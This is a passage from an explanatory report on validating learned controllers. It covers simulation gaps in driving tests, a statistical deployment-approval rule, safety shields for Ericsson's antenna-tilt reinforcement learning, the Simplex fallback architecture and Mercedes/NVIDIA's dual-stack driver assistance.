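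*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports a less reassuring result from a model car. The researchers drove the car around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeated the runs in a matching simulator. They also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives while software inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data. They tested a modular driving system, with separate programs for perception, planning and control, and an end-to-end system, in which a single neural network turned camera images into driving commands. The table gives the number of failed runs in the three most informative tests.

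| Test | Real model car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, harder obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, harder obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator produced both kinds of error, and it mispredicted every run of the end-to-end system in these two tests. To find why the modular system failed, the experimenters gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs, both in simulation and in reality, so the failures came from perception. The tests used few runs and a model car in a laboratory, so the results may not carry over to motorways. But automated cars rely on learned software for much of their perception, and a simulator that feeds it overly clean images does not realistically test the part whose behaviour is hardest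 to predict.

Simpler simulators can miss failures that detailed ones find. Sorokin and colleagues compared detailed simulators with simple ones that skip sensor simulation and give the driving system the true positions of other road users. The two kinds gave the same verdict in 62% to 79% of scenarios, depending on the driving system, but nearly always because the car passed in both. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. For cut-ins, searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, while searches in the detailed simulator found 129 failures on average.

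SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues' own method, trains a program to predict when the two simulators will agree, and uses the slower, detailed simulator only when it expects a disagreement. This raised the average to 177 confirmed failures in the same time, though they were confirmed by another simulator, not by a car on a road. SimFusion also missed some failures. For the emergency-braking tests, Sorokin and colleagues later re-ran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and that SimFusion had not sent to the detailed one, and a fifth of them were failures.

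Real tests also have gaps. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that a test track gives realistic data on the car but greatly simplifies the environment, and that engineers cannot reproduce the weather on demand. Comparing simulated and real tests may provide the most useful information. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), engineers compared 98 simulated manoeuvres with runs of a real vehicle and found a defect that neither set of data revealed alone.

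Whether a simulator is good enough depends on what a firm wants to conclude from it. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, who said that a simulator suited to testing planning may be useless for testing perception. One added that compressing a model to fit the car's computer can change its behaviour, so even a perfect simulated world could be testing the wrong software. UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones, and Euro NCAP, which rates cars for safety, accepts idealised perception in its virtual tests only within a set procedure that includes physical checks.

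### From test runs to a decision

A firm that trusts its simulator still has to decide whether the results are good enough. The nine practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* described using a mixture of requirements, coverage figures, distance driven and engineering judgement, and some admitted that time and money also affect when testing stops. None had a generally effective way to define "safe enough". Seven of the nine were existing contacts of the researchers, so other firms may do better, but the Swedish interviews contain no evidence that they do.

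*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal rule for this decision. The rule is a research proposal for industrial process control, tested only on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, and the car industry does not use it. It is interesting here because it states every step from a set of test runs to a yes or no.

The firm first writes a deployment contract. This sets out the conditions the policy must handle and how likely each is, for example how much sensor noise, delay and drift to expect. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% stressful. The contract also names the highest acceptable probability of failure (5%), a tolerance for wrong approvals (10%) and a fallback controller. Each simulated run receives a score

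f = 1 − (0.5 × v + 0.3 × c + 0.2 × t/H)

where v is the rate of limit violations, c is a measure of how bad the worst outcomes are, and t/H is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

The program chooses each test using a statistical model that predicts the score in untried conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It runs the next test where the predicted score is close to 0.8, the uncertainty is large, and the condition is likely under the contract. The firm would learn almost nothing from another run where the model confidently predicts 0.98, but a run at a predicted 0.81, in a condition that occurs at the plant every week, could change the decision. This method needed 152 runs per policy, compared with 280 to 320 for two rival methods. An older method that also samples near the 0.8 boundary but ignores the contract needed 185,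 so most of the reduction seems to come from testing near the boundary.

Counting failures in tests that cluster around trouble spots would exaggerate the failure rate, as it did with the short-gap cut-ins, so the rule instead uses a neural network to predict the policy's risk from a summary of the tests. Jang and colleagues then check the network on 500 other policies, whose failure rates they have measured in fresh conditions drawn from the contract. They calculate a safety margin from the cases in which the network underestimated the risk.

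Suppose the margin is two percentage points (an invented figure). A policy with a predicted risk of 1% has an upper estimate of 3%, below the 5% limit, so the rule approves it. A policy with a predicted risk of 9% is over the limit even before adding the margin, so the rule rejects it. If the predicted risk is 4%, the prediction is under the limit but the upper estimate of 6% is over it, so the rule abstains and the fallback controller runs the plant.

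Averaged over the two plants, 4.4% of the policies that the rule approved turned out to be unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline. The rule approved or rejected 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. When Jang and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 16.4%, higher than after any other change they tried, so abstaining improved safety more than the improved sampling did. Abstaining does not remove the risk, though, because robust model predictive control, the type of controller they used as the fallback, had an unsafe rate of 11.2% by the same measure.

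The formal guarantee is weaker than the results. It is that a policy drawn from the same source as the 500 has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved by the rule. It gives no assurance about the particular policy that a plant is about to install. If only 8% of the policies from that source were unsafe, a rule that approved every policy would also meet the bound. The guarantee also holds only if nobody has hand-picked the policy, whereas a firm would normally train several and submit the one that looks best.

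The results also depend on how accurately the contract states the operating conditions. When the real conditions differed from the stated ones by 10%, unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but it requires the firm to notice that conditions have changed.

A carmaker would find the contract hard to write because it would have to state how often every kind of traffic situation occurs. The carmaker would also need hundreds of separately trained driving systems for calibration, but it normally has one. The statistical model that picks the tests can handle about five to ten conditions, and a single cut-in uses four of them.

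## Shields for learned controllers in mobile networks

A shield works while the controller is running, unlike scenario tests, which take place before deployment. It blocks unsafe actions from outside the controller, so engineers can use it even when they can't read the policy. They do need a model of the system under control, and most doubts about shields concern that model. Researchers at Ericsson, the Swedish network equipment maker, have designed several shields for learned controllers that tilt mobile antennas.

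### The risk of trying out antenna angles

A mobile network divides an area into cells, and each cell has an antenna that points slightly downwards. A steeper angle concentrates the signal near the mast, which lets the cell handle more traffic and reduces interference with neighbouring cells. But too steep an angle leaves people at the edge of the cell without a signal. Operators can change the angle electrically without visiting the mast.

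Good antenna angles are hard to find because each cell's performance also depends on its neighbours' angles. The simulated network in Ericsson's studies has 21 cells. If each antenna can be set to any whole number of degrees from 1 to 16, there are 16²¹ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Ericsson's *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks* adds that the industry lacks adequate models of how users move, how demand varies and how signals spread through a city. Operators have mostly relied on rules written by experts.

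Reinforcement learning can improve on those rules, but it learns by trying actions, including bad ones. On a live network, a bad antenna angle can cut off customers. Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues wrote in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the risk of worse service had kept learned tilt control out of real networks altogether. Live experiments are also slow. In *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026), a base station changes its tilt only at fixed intervals, so each observation from the physical network takes a whole interval to collect. The learner therefore gets part of its data from a simulated copy of the network.

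### How engineers compute a shield

The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard way to compute a shield. Engineers start with a safety rule, for example that interference must never reach level 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. They then build a simplified model of the network, which lists its possible states and, for each action in each state, every state that could follow. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. It contains no probabilities, because the computation assumes that every action leads to the worst of its possible outcomes.

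The table gives an invented model for one cell. The policy can tilt the antenna up by a degree, hold it or tilt it down. At level 4 the cell is so close to the limit that a burst of traffic in a neighbouring cell could push it to level 5 whatever the policy does.

| Level now | After tilting up | After holding | After tilting down | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | all three |
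| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 | all three |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 | all three |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 2 or 3 | hold, tilt down |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 5 | none |
| 5 | breach | breach | breach | none |

The computation works backwards from the breach. It keeps a set D of dangerous states, which at first contains only level 5, and enlarges it in passes:

D₀ = {5}

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : every action in state s has a possible outcome in Dₖ}

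The first pass adds level 4 to D, because all three actions there may lead to level 5. The second pass would add any state in which every action may lead to level 4 or 5. At level 3, tilting up may lead to level 4, but holding and tilting down can't, so level 3 stays safe. D has stopped growing, so the computation ends. The shield then allows an action only if none of its possible outcomes is in D, so it blocks tilting up at level 3.

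The blocked step would have taken the cell to level 4, which is not a breach but leaves the policy with no safe action. A simpler filter that blocked only actions leading directly to level 5 would have allowed that step. The cell may still end up at level 4, for example if it is already there when engineers switch the shield on, so the shield needs a response chosen in advance, such as taking the least risky action or switching to a simpler controller.

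Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, but 21 cells have far more tilt combinations than that. Ericsson's designs avoid this problem by running the same policy separately in each cell, but each cell must then treat its neighbours as part of the environment.

### Filters, corrections and two kinds of guarantee

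Engineers can place a shield before or after the policy's choice. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions, and the policy picks the one it rates highest. At level 3, the policy would choose between holding the antenna where it is and tilting it down. In post-shielding, the policy picks from all actions, and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. If the policy picks tilting up at level 3, the shield might hold the antenna in place instead.

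Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing controller because it only has to intercept the output, but it can interfere with learning. If the policy selects an upward tilt, the shield keeps the antenna still, and service improves, a careless set-up would reward the upward tilt. Engineers have to attach the reward to the action the shield carried out. Pre-shielding avoids this problem but needs a learning program that can accept a list of forbidden actions.

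The shield in the table guarantees that interference never reaches level 5, provided the model is right and the cell starts at level 3 or below. Where an absolute guarantee is impossible or would rule out too many actions, engineers can add probabilities to the model and set a limit on risk. The shield then allows an action if the chance of a breach within a set number of steps stays below the limit, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action. Suppose that tilting down at level 4 leads to level 5 2% of the time and otherwise returns the cell to level 3. A shield with a 3% limit would allow the policy to move from level 3 to level 4.

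This kind of limit applies to each decision, not to the whole deployment. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a policy may take a permitted risk at every step and so exceed the total risk that the engineers meant to allow. If a controller takes a 1% risk once a day, the chance of at least one breach in 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An operator who reads "1%" as the risk of the whole deployment would greatly underestimate it.

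Könighofer and colleagues tested shields with different risk limits on a simulated drone that delivers a package between buildings, while wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and riskiest gap. A shield that allowed no risk sent it all the way round a building, which lowered its final reward. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps, the drone flew between the buildings slightly farther from the walls, learned faster and received a higher reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield. The absolute guarantee therefore reduced performance, as the economic argument for predictability assumes, but a looser one improved it, partly because a learner kept away from crashes spends more of its training on useful routes.

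### Three designs from Ericsson

Ericsson's researchers published three approaches to safe tilt control in 2020 and 2021. They tested all three in simulated city networks with seven base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users.

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2021) tested two ways for a shield to choose between a learned policy's proposals and those of a baseline that operators already trust, such as an existing set of tilt rules. In the first, a separate model, trained on past data, predicts coverage, capacity and signal quality after each proposed change, and the shield carries out the proposal with the best prediction. In the second, the shield chooses at random, but at first it nearly always follows the baseline. Each time recent rewards match or beat earlier ones, the policy's chance of being chosen rises by ten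 percentage points.

Without a shield, the learner started out much worse than the existing rules. With either shielding method, it performed about as well as the rules from the beginning and later beat them in most cases. The prediction model worked about as well when trained on data from a real network, but the tests were still simulated.

Neither method enforces a fixed limit, so neither is a shield in the strict sense. The first looks one step ahead and picks the better of two proposed actions, even if both are poor. The second doesn't examine the proposed action, and controls only how often the policy's actions are used. Aumayr and colleagues define safety as doing at least as well as the baseline, and they acknowledge that the approach fails where no safe baseline exists. For an operator with years of experience with its own rules, a promise to at least match the baseline may be more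 useful than a formal guarantee, because it doesn't require agreement on what counts as a breach.

Vannella and colleagues trained a new policy on records of what happened under the existing rules, without running the learner on the network. For each situation and action, the program counts how many similar cases the records contain. If the count is below a set threshold, the policy must copy the old rules. Otherwise, it may choose the action with the best predicted result. A very high threshold makes the new policy identical to the old rules, while a threshold of zero removes the restriction.

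With the threshold at 100, the average reward in the simulator was −0.219 for the existing rules, −0.151 for the new policy, and −0.141 for the best policy the researchers could find. The new policy thus closed 87% of the gap between the existing rules and the best policy. It closed a similar share when they averaged only the worst 5% of runs, so the overall improvement did not come at the expense of those runs. But the results varied widely with the threshold, especially for the worst-served cell. Vannella and colleagues suspect that this is because the existing rules nearly always respond to a situation in the same way, so the records contain little about alternatives. This would be a problem for most operators, because their rules are also consistent.

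Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, built a shield closer to the standard kind. An engineer states the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". One program turns the rule into an automaton, a diagram of the sequences of events that satisfy it. Another builds a model of the network from the learner's simulation records. It keeps only the measurements used in the rule, groups their values into a few ranges, and estimates how often each action leads from one state to another. A search through the combined model and automaton finds the sequences that would break the rule, and the shield blocks any action with a 10% chance of starting one. If no safe sequence exists, the engineer has to relax the rule, which Nikou and colleagues did by trial and error.

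For a rule on interference, coverage and quality, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76% to 81.6% and total reward by 68.5%, but nearly a fifth of the states were still unsafe. In another comparison, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. Nikou and colleagues say that a limit stricter than 10% would reduce the number of unsafe states further.

*Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou and Orlić, 2021) describes a screen on which a network engineer can select a rule and see the chosen actions in blue and the blocked ones in red. The engineer still has to know exactly what the rule means, because a shield enforces the rule's formula even if the engineer meant something else. One of the paper's rules, as worded, is that the antenna never overshoots (sends its signal too far into other cells) and eventually achieves high coverage and quality. The formula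 beside it requires only that the antenna eventually stop overshooting, so an antenna that overshot for most of a year and then stopped would satisfy it. This mismatch may only be a slip in the paper.

### What operators use now

Operators were at first reluctant to use reinforcement learning on live networks, but by 2022 Ericsson was reporting that such controllers, trained in simulators, had raised download speeds by 12% in one operator's network and cut transmission power by 20% in another's. Ericsson now sells a learned tilt controller, the RET Cell Shaper, as an "rApp", an application that runs on a network management platform. Ericsson reports that the controller raised download speeds by 11% across a cluster of cells, but that figure comes from a single, highly congested case.

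Ericsson's documents don't make clear whether engineers approve each change. Ericsson lists both the product and a sister product for more advanced antennas as not closed-loop. *rApps for best user experience* says the two deliver "optimization proposals" within minutes, which suggests that a person decides what to do with them. However, the product description also covers carrying out the change, and Ericsson's *Remote Electrical Tilt* describes the tilt adjustment as automatic. The software can probably make the change itself once someone has released it.

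For some of its other applications, Ericsson relies on undoing or stopping changes. One corrects errors in network settings, either with approval or automatically, and can restore the old settings if it detects worse performance. Another halts energy-saving measures when service falls below thresholds set by the operator. Rules like these need only a measurement and a threshold, not a model of what an action will do. They act only after some harm has occurred, so a carmaker couldn't rely on them to deal with collisions, which can't be undone. In a mobile network, a bad antenna angle usually does little damage in the minutes before the software reverses it.

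The industry uses six levels defined by the trade body TM Forum, from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), to describe how work is divided between people and software. At Level 3, according to Nokia, machines help people decide but still depend on human oversight. At Level 4, according to Telecoms Tech News, the system analyses the situation, decides and acts, while people set the objective. Assessors score each task in each part of a network separately, so an operator can be at Level 4 for saving energy but only Level 2 for tilting antennas.

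Estimates of how many operators have reached each level vary widely. Van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam (2026), in *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations*, surveyed 50 large operators for Ericsson and placed 58% at Level 2 and 14% at Level 3. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports a TM Forum survey in which 21% of respondents put their companies at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. It also reports an Accenture study that put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum found its own assessment tool too subjective. Even a perfect tool would measure only who makes the decisions, so a network could reach Level 4 and still fail in ways its operator can't foresee.

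Some operators do let software act alone. One North American engineering lead told van der Lande and colleagues that when a site fails, the system tilts neighbouring antennas to fill the gap and "we just let it run". Customers in the gap have already lost their signal, so a poor angle can't make things much worse for them. Fierce Network reports that, according to T-Mobile's technology chief, the company's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, but that count doesn't measure how much the adjustments helped. In Japan, TM Forum has validated Rakuten Mobile at Level 4 for saving energy. Rakuten Symphony, a sister company that sells network software, reports closed-loop energy savings of about 20% with no effect on measures of customer experience.

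Most of the other recent results come from trials and partial deployments. AT&T began using its first third-party rApp on its live network in July 2025, after what Converge Digest describes as extensive testing. KDDI tested a controller for interference on about 1,500 5G cells and 1,300 4G cells in early 2026, and TelecomTV's *Ericsson and KDDI succeed in AI uplink optimisation field trial* reports average speed gains of 3.1% and 9.6%. T-Mobile's trial of a neural network that predicts radio conditions inside its base stations raised download speeds by up to 15%. This matched earlier tests in smaller areas, according to TelecomTV's *T-Mobile 5G-Advanced network achieves world first with Ericsson AI-RAN innovation*. Small live tests may therefore be a better guide to large ones than simulation was to the real plant in Darmstadt.

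Verizon announced the largest plan in November 2026, a nationwide rollout of the Ericsson platform that runs such applications. The first deployments are due by the end of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller*. In the field, the Cell Shaper for advanced antennas raised download speeds by up to 8.9% and upload speeds by up to 8%. IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* notes that these are maximum gains, not averages, and that the companies have not disclosed the area, duration or baseline. Verizon is still working towards Level 4.

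None of these companies mentions a shield computed from a model. They describe testing, approval, thresholds and rollback, which fits what operators told Brown about how they build trust. Some of the products may contain shields that the companies don't advertise, but there is no public evidence that an operator has accepted a formal guarantee as grounds for removing the engineer.

### When the model is wrong

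Operators have good reason not to rely on the guarantee alone. It holds only as far as the model is correct, as Könighofer and colleagues accept. If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the policy out of it. A shield also cannot correct a faulty measurement. If a sensor reports level 2 when the true level is 3, the shield will allow the antenna to tilt up.

Engineers who don't know how likely each outcome is can partly solve the problem by assuming the worst. They treat the surroundings as an opponent, so they need to know only which outcomes are possible. This helps a great deal where data are scarce, but it can also rule out every action. Suppose interference level 4 is unsafe, and a neighbouring cell can raise interference by one level at any moment, whatever the policy does. Every action at level 3 may lead to level 4, so the computation rules out level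 3 as well, and then 2, 1 and 0 in turn. With no safe action left, the engineers have to weaken the rule or go back to probabilities.

Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes a lot of data. If an action has led to no breach in 20 independent trials, its risk could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence), which is above the limit that Nikou and colleagues used. Showing that the risk is below 10% takes 29 trials without a breach, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. A model with three measurements, each sorted into ten ranges, has 1,000 states. With three actions per state and 29 trials of each action, it requires 87,000 observations. With five measurements, it requires 8.7 million.

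This is why Nikou and colleagues kept only the measurements named in the rule, out of the 15 to 45 that described each cell. A measurement they dropped may still affect what happens next. They left it to later work to measure how much the simplification reduces accuracy and to derive guarantees that account for how far the model can be trusted.

Networks also change after engineers have built the model. In an example from Ericsson, one application adjusts antenna tilt and power to improve coverage while another, from a different developer, adjusts the same settings to increase capacity. A shield computed for the first may not account for the second. Ericsson's platform is meant to resolve such conflicts before it carries out any proposed change, but it can do so only for applications that run on the platform.

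Better data on each site can bring the model closer to the real network. *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a tilt controller on phone measurements, simulations of radio waves and records of network performance. The method in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) needs much less of a model at the start. It fits a statistical model to a small number of live trials, tests only settings that this model predicts are safe, and uses data from similar parts of the network. It still assumes that similar settings and areas behave alike, which a single tall building can make false.

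Könighofer and colleagues list as open questions how to obtain a reliable model and how to keep a guarantee valid as the world changes. In a mobile network, a rollback rule covers some of the remaining risk because it responds to the service customers actually receive, so it works even when the shield's model is wrong. The shield is still useful because it prevents some harm that a rollback could stop only after it had begun.

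## Fallback controllers and protective stops in cars and robots

A car heading for a wall needs a safeguard that acts while there is still room to stop, so a rollback rule like those mobile operators use would come too late. Makers of cars and robots therefore often pair a learned controller with a fallback controller, or with a function that stops the machine when a person comes too close. As with a shield, engineers can rely on such a pair without understanding the learned policy, provided the takeover comes early enough and leads to a safe state.

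### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two programs so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified serves as the fallback. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to the fallback before the machine reaches a state from which the fallback couldn't recover it.

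The monitor only has to check that, after carrying out the learned controller's command, the machine will still be in a state from which the fallback can recover. It doesn't need to determine whether the command is good. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) compares the problem to sorting a list. If a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, a simple check can confirm that its output is in order, and a slow, proven program can redo the job if it isn't. Nobody can check a steering command for correctness in that way, because there may be no agreed right answer.

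*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the states from which a fallback controller can keep a machine safe. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the machine in recoverable states indefinitely. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 15 metres per second is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time.

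Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. It carries two sets of flight control software. The normal controller is new and complex, while the secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

It may seem that three good controllers and a majority vote would be safer than one good controller and one crude one. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper of the same name, gives the reason to doubt it. Sha models the reliability of a program as

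R = e^(−C/E)

where C is the program's complexity and E the effort spent on getting it right. With a complexity of 1 and ten units of effort, one program is 90% reliable. If three teams share the same ten units, each program is only 74% reliable and a majority vote between them is right 83% of the time. Suppose a firm instead spends eight units on the complex program and two on a fallback with a tenth of the complexity. Their reliabilities are then 88% and 95%, and if the monitor always notices a failure, the pair fails less than 1% of the time.

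That last figure is too optimistic because it is based on the assumptions that the two programs fail independently and that the monitor is perfect. Sha concedes that such assumptions are hard to meet. The comparison still shows why the fallback should be simple. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the fallback needn't do the same job as the learned controller. A fallback that can only stop a delivery robot is good enough if stopping is safe.

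Engineers need a model of the machine to find the recoverable states. If the machine behaves roughly linearly, they can compute the largest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere with one dimension per measurement) that fits inside the safety limits and that the machine's state will never leave under the fallback's control. The monitor switches to the fallback when the state reaches the ellipsoid's surface. According to Foo, chemical plants often lack a precise enough model, so engineers there may have to find the region by experiment. Sha's group also tested the idea publicly by letting anyone upload control software, including deliberately buggy software, over the web to a real inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end. The system detected the deteriorating control and took over before the rod fell.

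Verifying the fallback in advance isn't always possible either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. At each step, the fallback proposes a sequence of commands that should bring the machine to safety. The monitor accepts the learned controller's next command only if it can confirm that such a sequence would still work afterwards. If it can't, the machine follows the last sequence that passed. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The method takes extra computing time because the monitor has to predict the machine's motion at every step.

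### Switching late, switching often and sharing a sensor

Take a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

d = v × t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 m

The monitor must switch while the obstacle is at least 21.75 metres away. If it checks only every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, so the limit becomes 23.25 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general version of this margin, which depends on how fast the state can change and how long the monitor waits between checks.

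If the monitor switches at 15 metres instead, the car covers three metres before the brakes act and has 12 left. It hits the obstacle at 9 metres per second, or 32 km/h, even though the fallback worked correctly. A wrong assumption about the road can also cause a collision. If a wet surface allows braking at only 4 m/s² and the monitor switches at 21.75 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 8.7 metres per second.

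A monitor that always assumes the worst road switches to the fallback controller too often. On ice that limits braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 59.25 metres to stop. A learned driver that brakes gently for the back of a queue, also at 2 m/s², starts braking about 56 metres away. A monitor set for ice would therefore take over at every queue on a dry road, and the firm would have paid for a learned driver it hardly uses.

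A monitor can also switch back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback. The fallback brakes until the gap is acceptable, the learned controller returns and speeds up, and the monitor switches again. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists this chattering as a known problem of safety filters, which are components that correct a controller's commands. In the car, one remedy is to hand control back only when the gap is much larger than the one that triggered the takeover. The traditional Simplex design avoids this because the fallback keeps control once it has it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, found little work on how to switch back. Their design returns control to the learned controller and also retrains its network on the situations that led to a takeover. They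 tried it on a simulated ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

Some designers would rather blend the two controllers than switch between them. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives each controller's command a weight and shifts the weights gradually, which avoids a sudden jerk. But two safe commands can average to an unsafe one. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average goes straight into it. Blended controllers are also hard to certify, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction*.

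The hardest failure to design away is an error in a sensor that the learned driver and its monitor share. Suppose a dirty camera puts the obstacle 30 metres away when it is 20. The learned driver does not brake yet. If the monitor uses the same camera, it does not brake either, because 30 metres is above its 21.75-metre threshold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the learned driver misses one obstacle in 10,000 and a separate monitor misses one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss about one obstacle in 10 million. But if a tenth of the driver's misses come from glare that also blinds the monitor, both miss about one in 100,000, which is a hundred times worse. Testing each part separately would not reveal this difference.

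### Two driving programs in one Mercedes

The best-documented pairing of a learned driver with rule-based safety software in a car on sale is MB.Drive Assist Pro, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz. This driver-assistance system steers, brakes and changes lanes in city traffic. NVIDIA describes it as a dual stack, in which an end-to-end learned driver does the core driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. A stack is a full set of driving software, and "classical" means that engineers wrote its rules. Mercedes software chief Magnus Östberg said in *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist* that the driving software was "no longer on a rule-based stack".

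La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* in October 2026 that the system had launched for customers in China and North America and would reach Stuttgart and Munich by the end of the year. It is Level 2 on the car industry's scale, so a person must supervise it. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set conditions and nobody has to take over.

NVIDIA's reasons for keeping the classical stack match the economic argument for predictability. NVIDIA says the design is meant to make cars "predictable, verifiable and resilient". A later post about robotaxis says that "regulators require more than performance", and that the rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, behave within defined bounds.

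The companies are less clear about which stack the car follows when the two disagree. TechInformed (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" goes back to the simpler system when confidence is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports a different account from NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq, in which the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the learned driver's. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows a third arrangement. The learned driver's plan passes through guardrails and a check for anomalies and uncertainty, and the car then follows either the validated plan or a fallback plan.

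One system could combine all of these switching rules, but they don't all catch the same errors. Suppose the learned controller classifies a pale lorry across the road as open sky, with high confidence. A rule based on the controller's own confidence would leave it in charge. A rule that compares paths would also miss the lorry if it scored them using the same faulty perception data. An emergency brake with its own radar would probably catch the error. So a buyer who knows only that the car has a safety stack cannot predict what it will do in front of the lorry.

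Quartz reported from a test ride in San Francisco that, for every input, the system runs ten quick predictions of what will happen next and acts when eight agree. If one model makes all ten predictions, their agreement shows that the model is consistent, but it could still be wrong.

These accounts omit the thresholds for switching, how often the fallback takes over on the road, and how control returns to the learned driver. They also omit whether the fallback plan is to drive on or to stop, and whether the two stacks share cameras. Digital Today reports that Mercedes runs redundant algorithms in parallel to reduce recognition errors, and NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. That suggests some separation, but redundant algorithms can still use the same camera. NVIDIA's current page, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, mentions only "independent safety checks".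 Inspectors have certified some of NVIDIA's development processes, but that doesn't answer these questions.

In the version on sale, the driver is the last fallback. According to Quartz, NVIDIA's head of automotive, Ali Kani, said that a Level 2 car tells its driver "you cannot trust me". Mercedes-Benz lets the driver steer while the system is active. This makes the missing details less urgent, but a human is a slow fallback. If an inattentive driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the stopping distance given earlier grows from 21.75 to 41.25 metres. Digital Today quotes a Mercedes manager who raised the same worry about drivers taking their hands off the wheel.

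RoboHorizon and Quartz both report that the whole system also runs on a single chip. If that chip fails, both stacks fail. Kani said that Level 4 needs more computing power and redundant sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The planned robotaxi version of the Mercedes S-Class is to have these. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, lists cameras, radar, lidar and redundant computers alongside the two stacks. Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA extended their partnership in October 2026, partly to develop driverless limousines, but Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, notes that they gave no models or dates.

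### The case against a second stack

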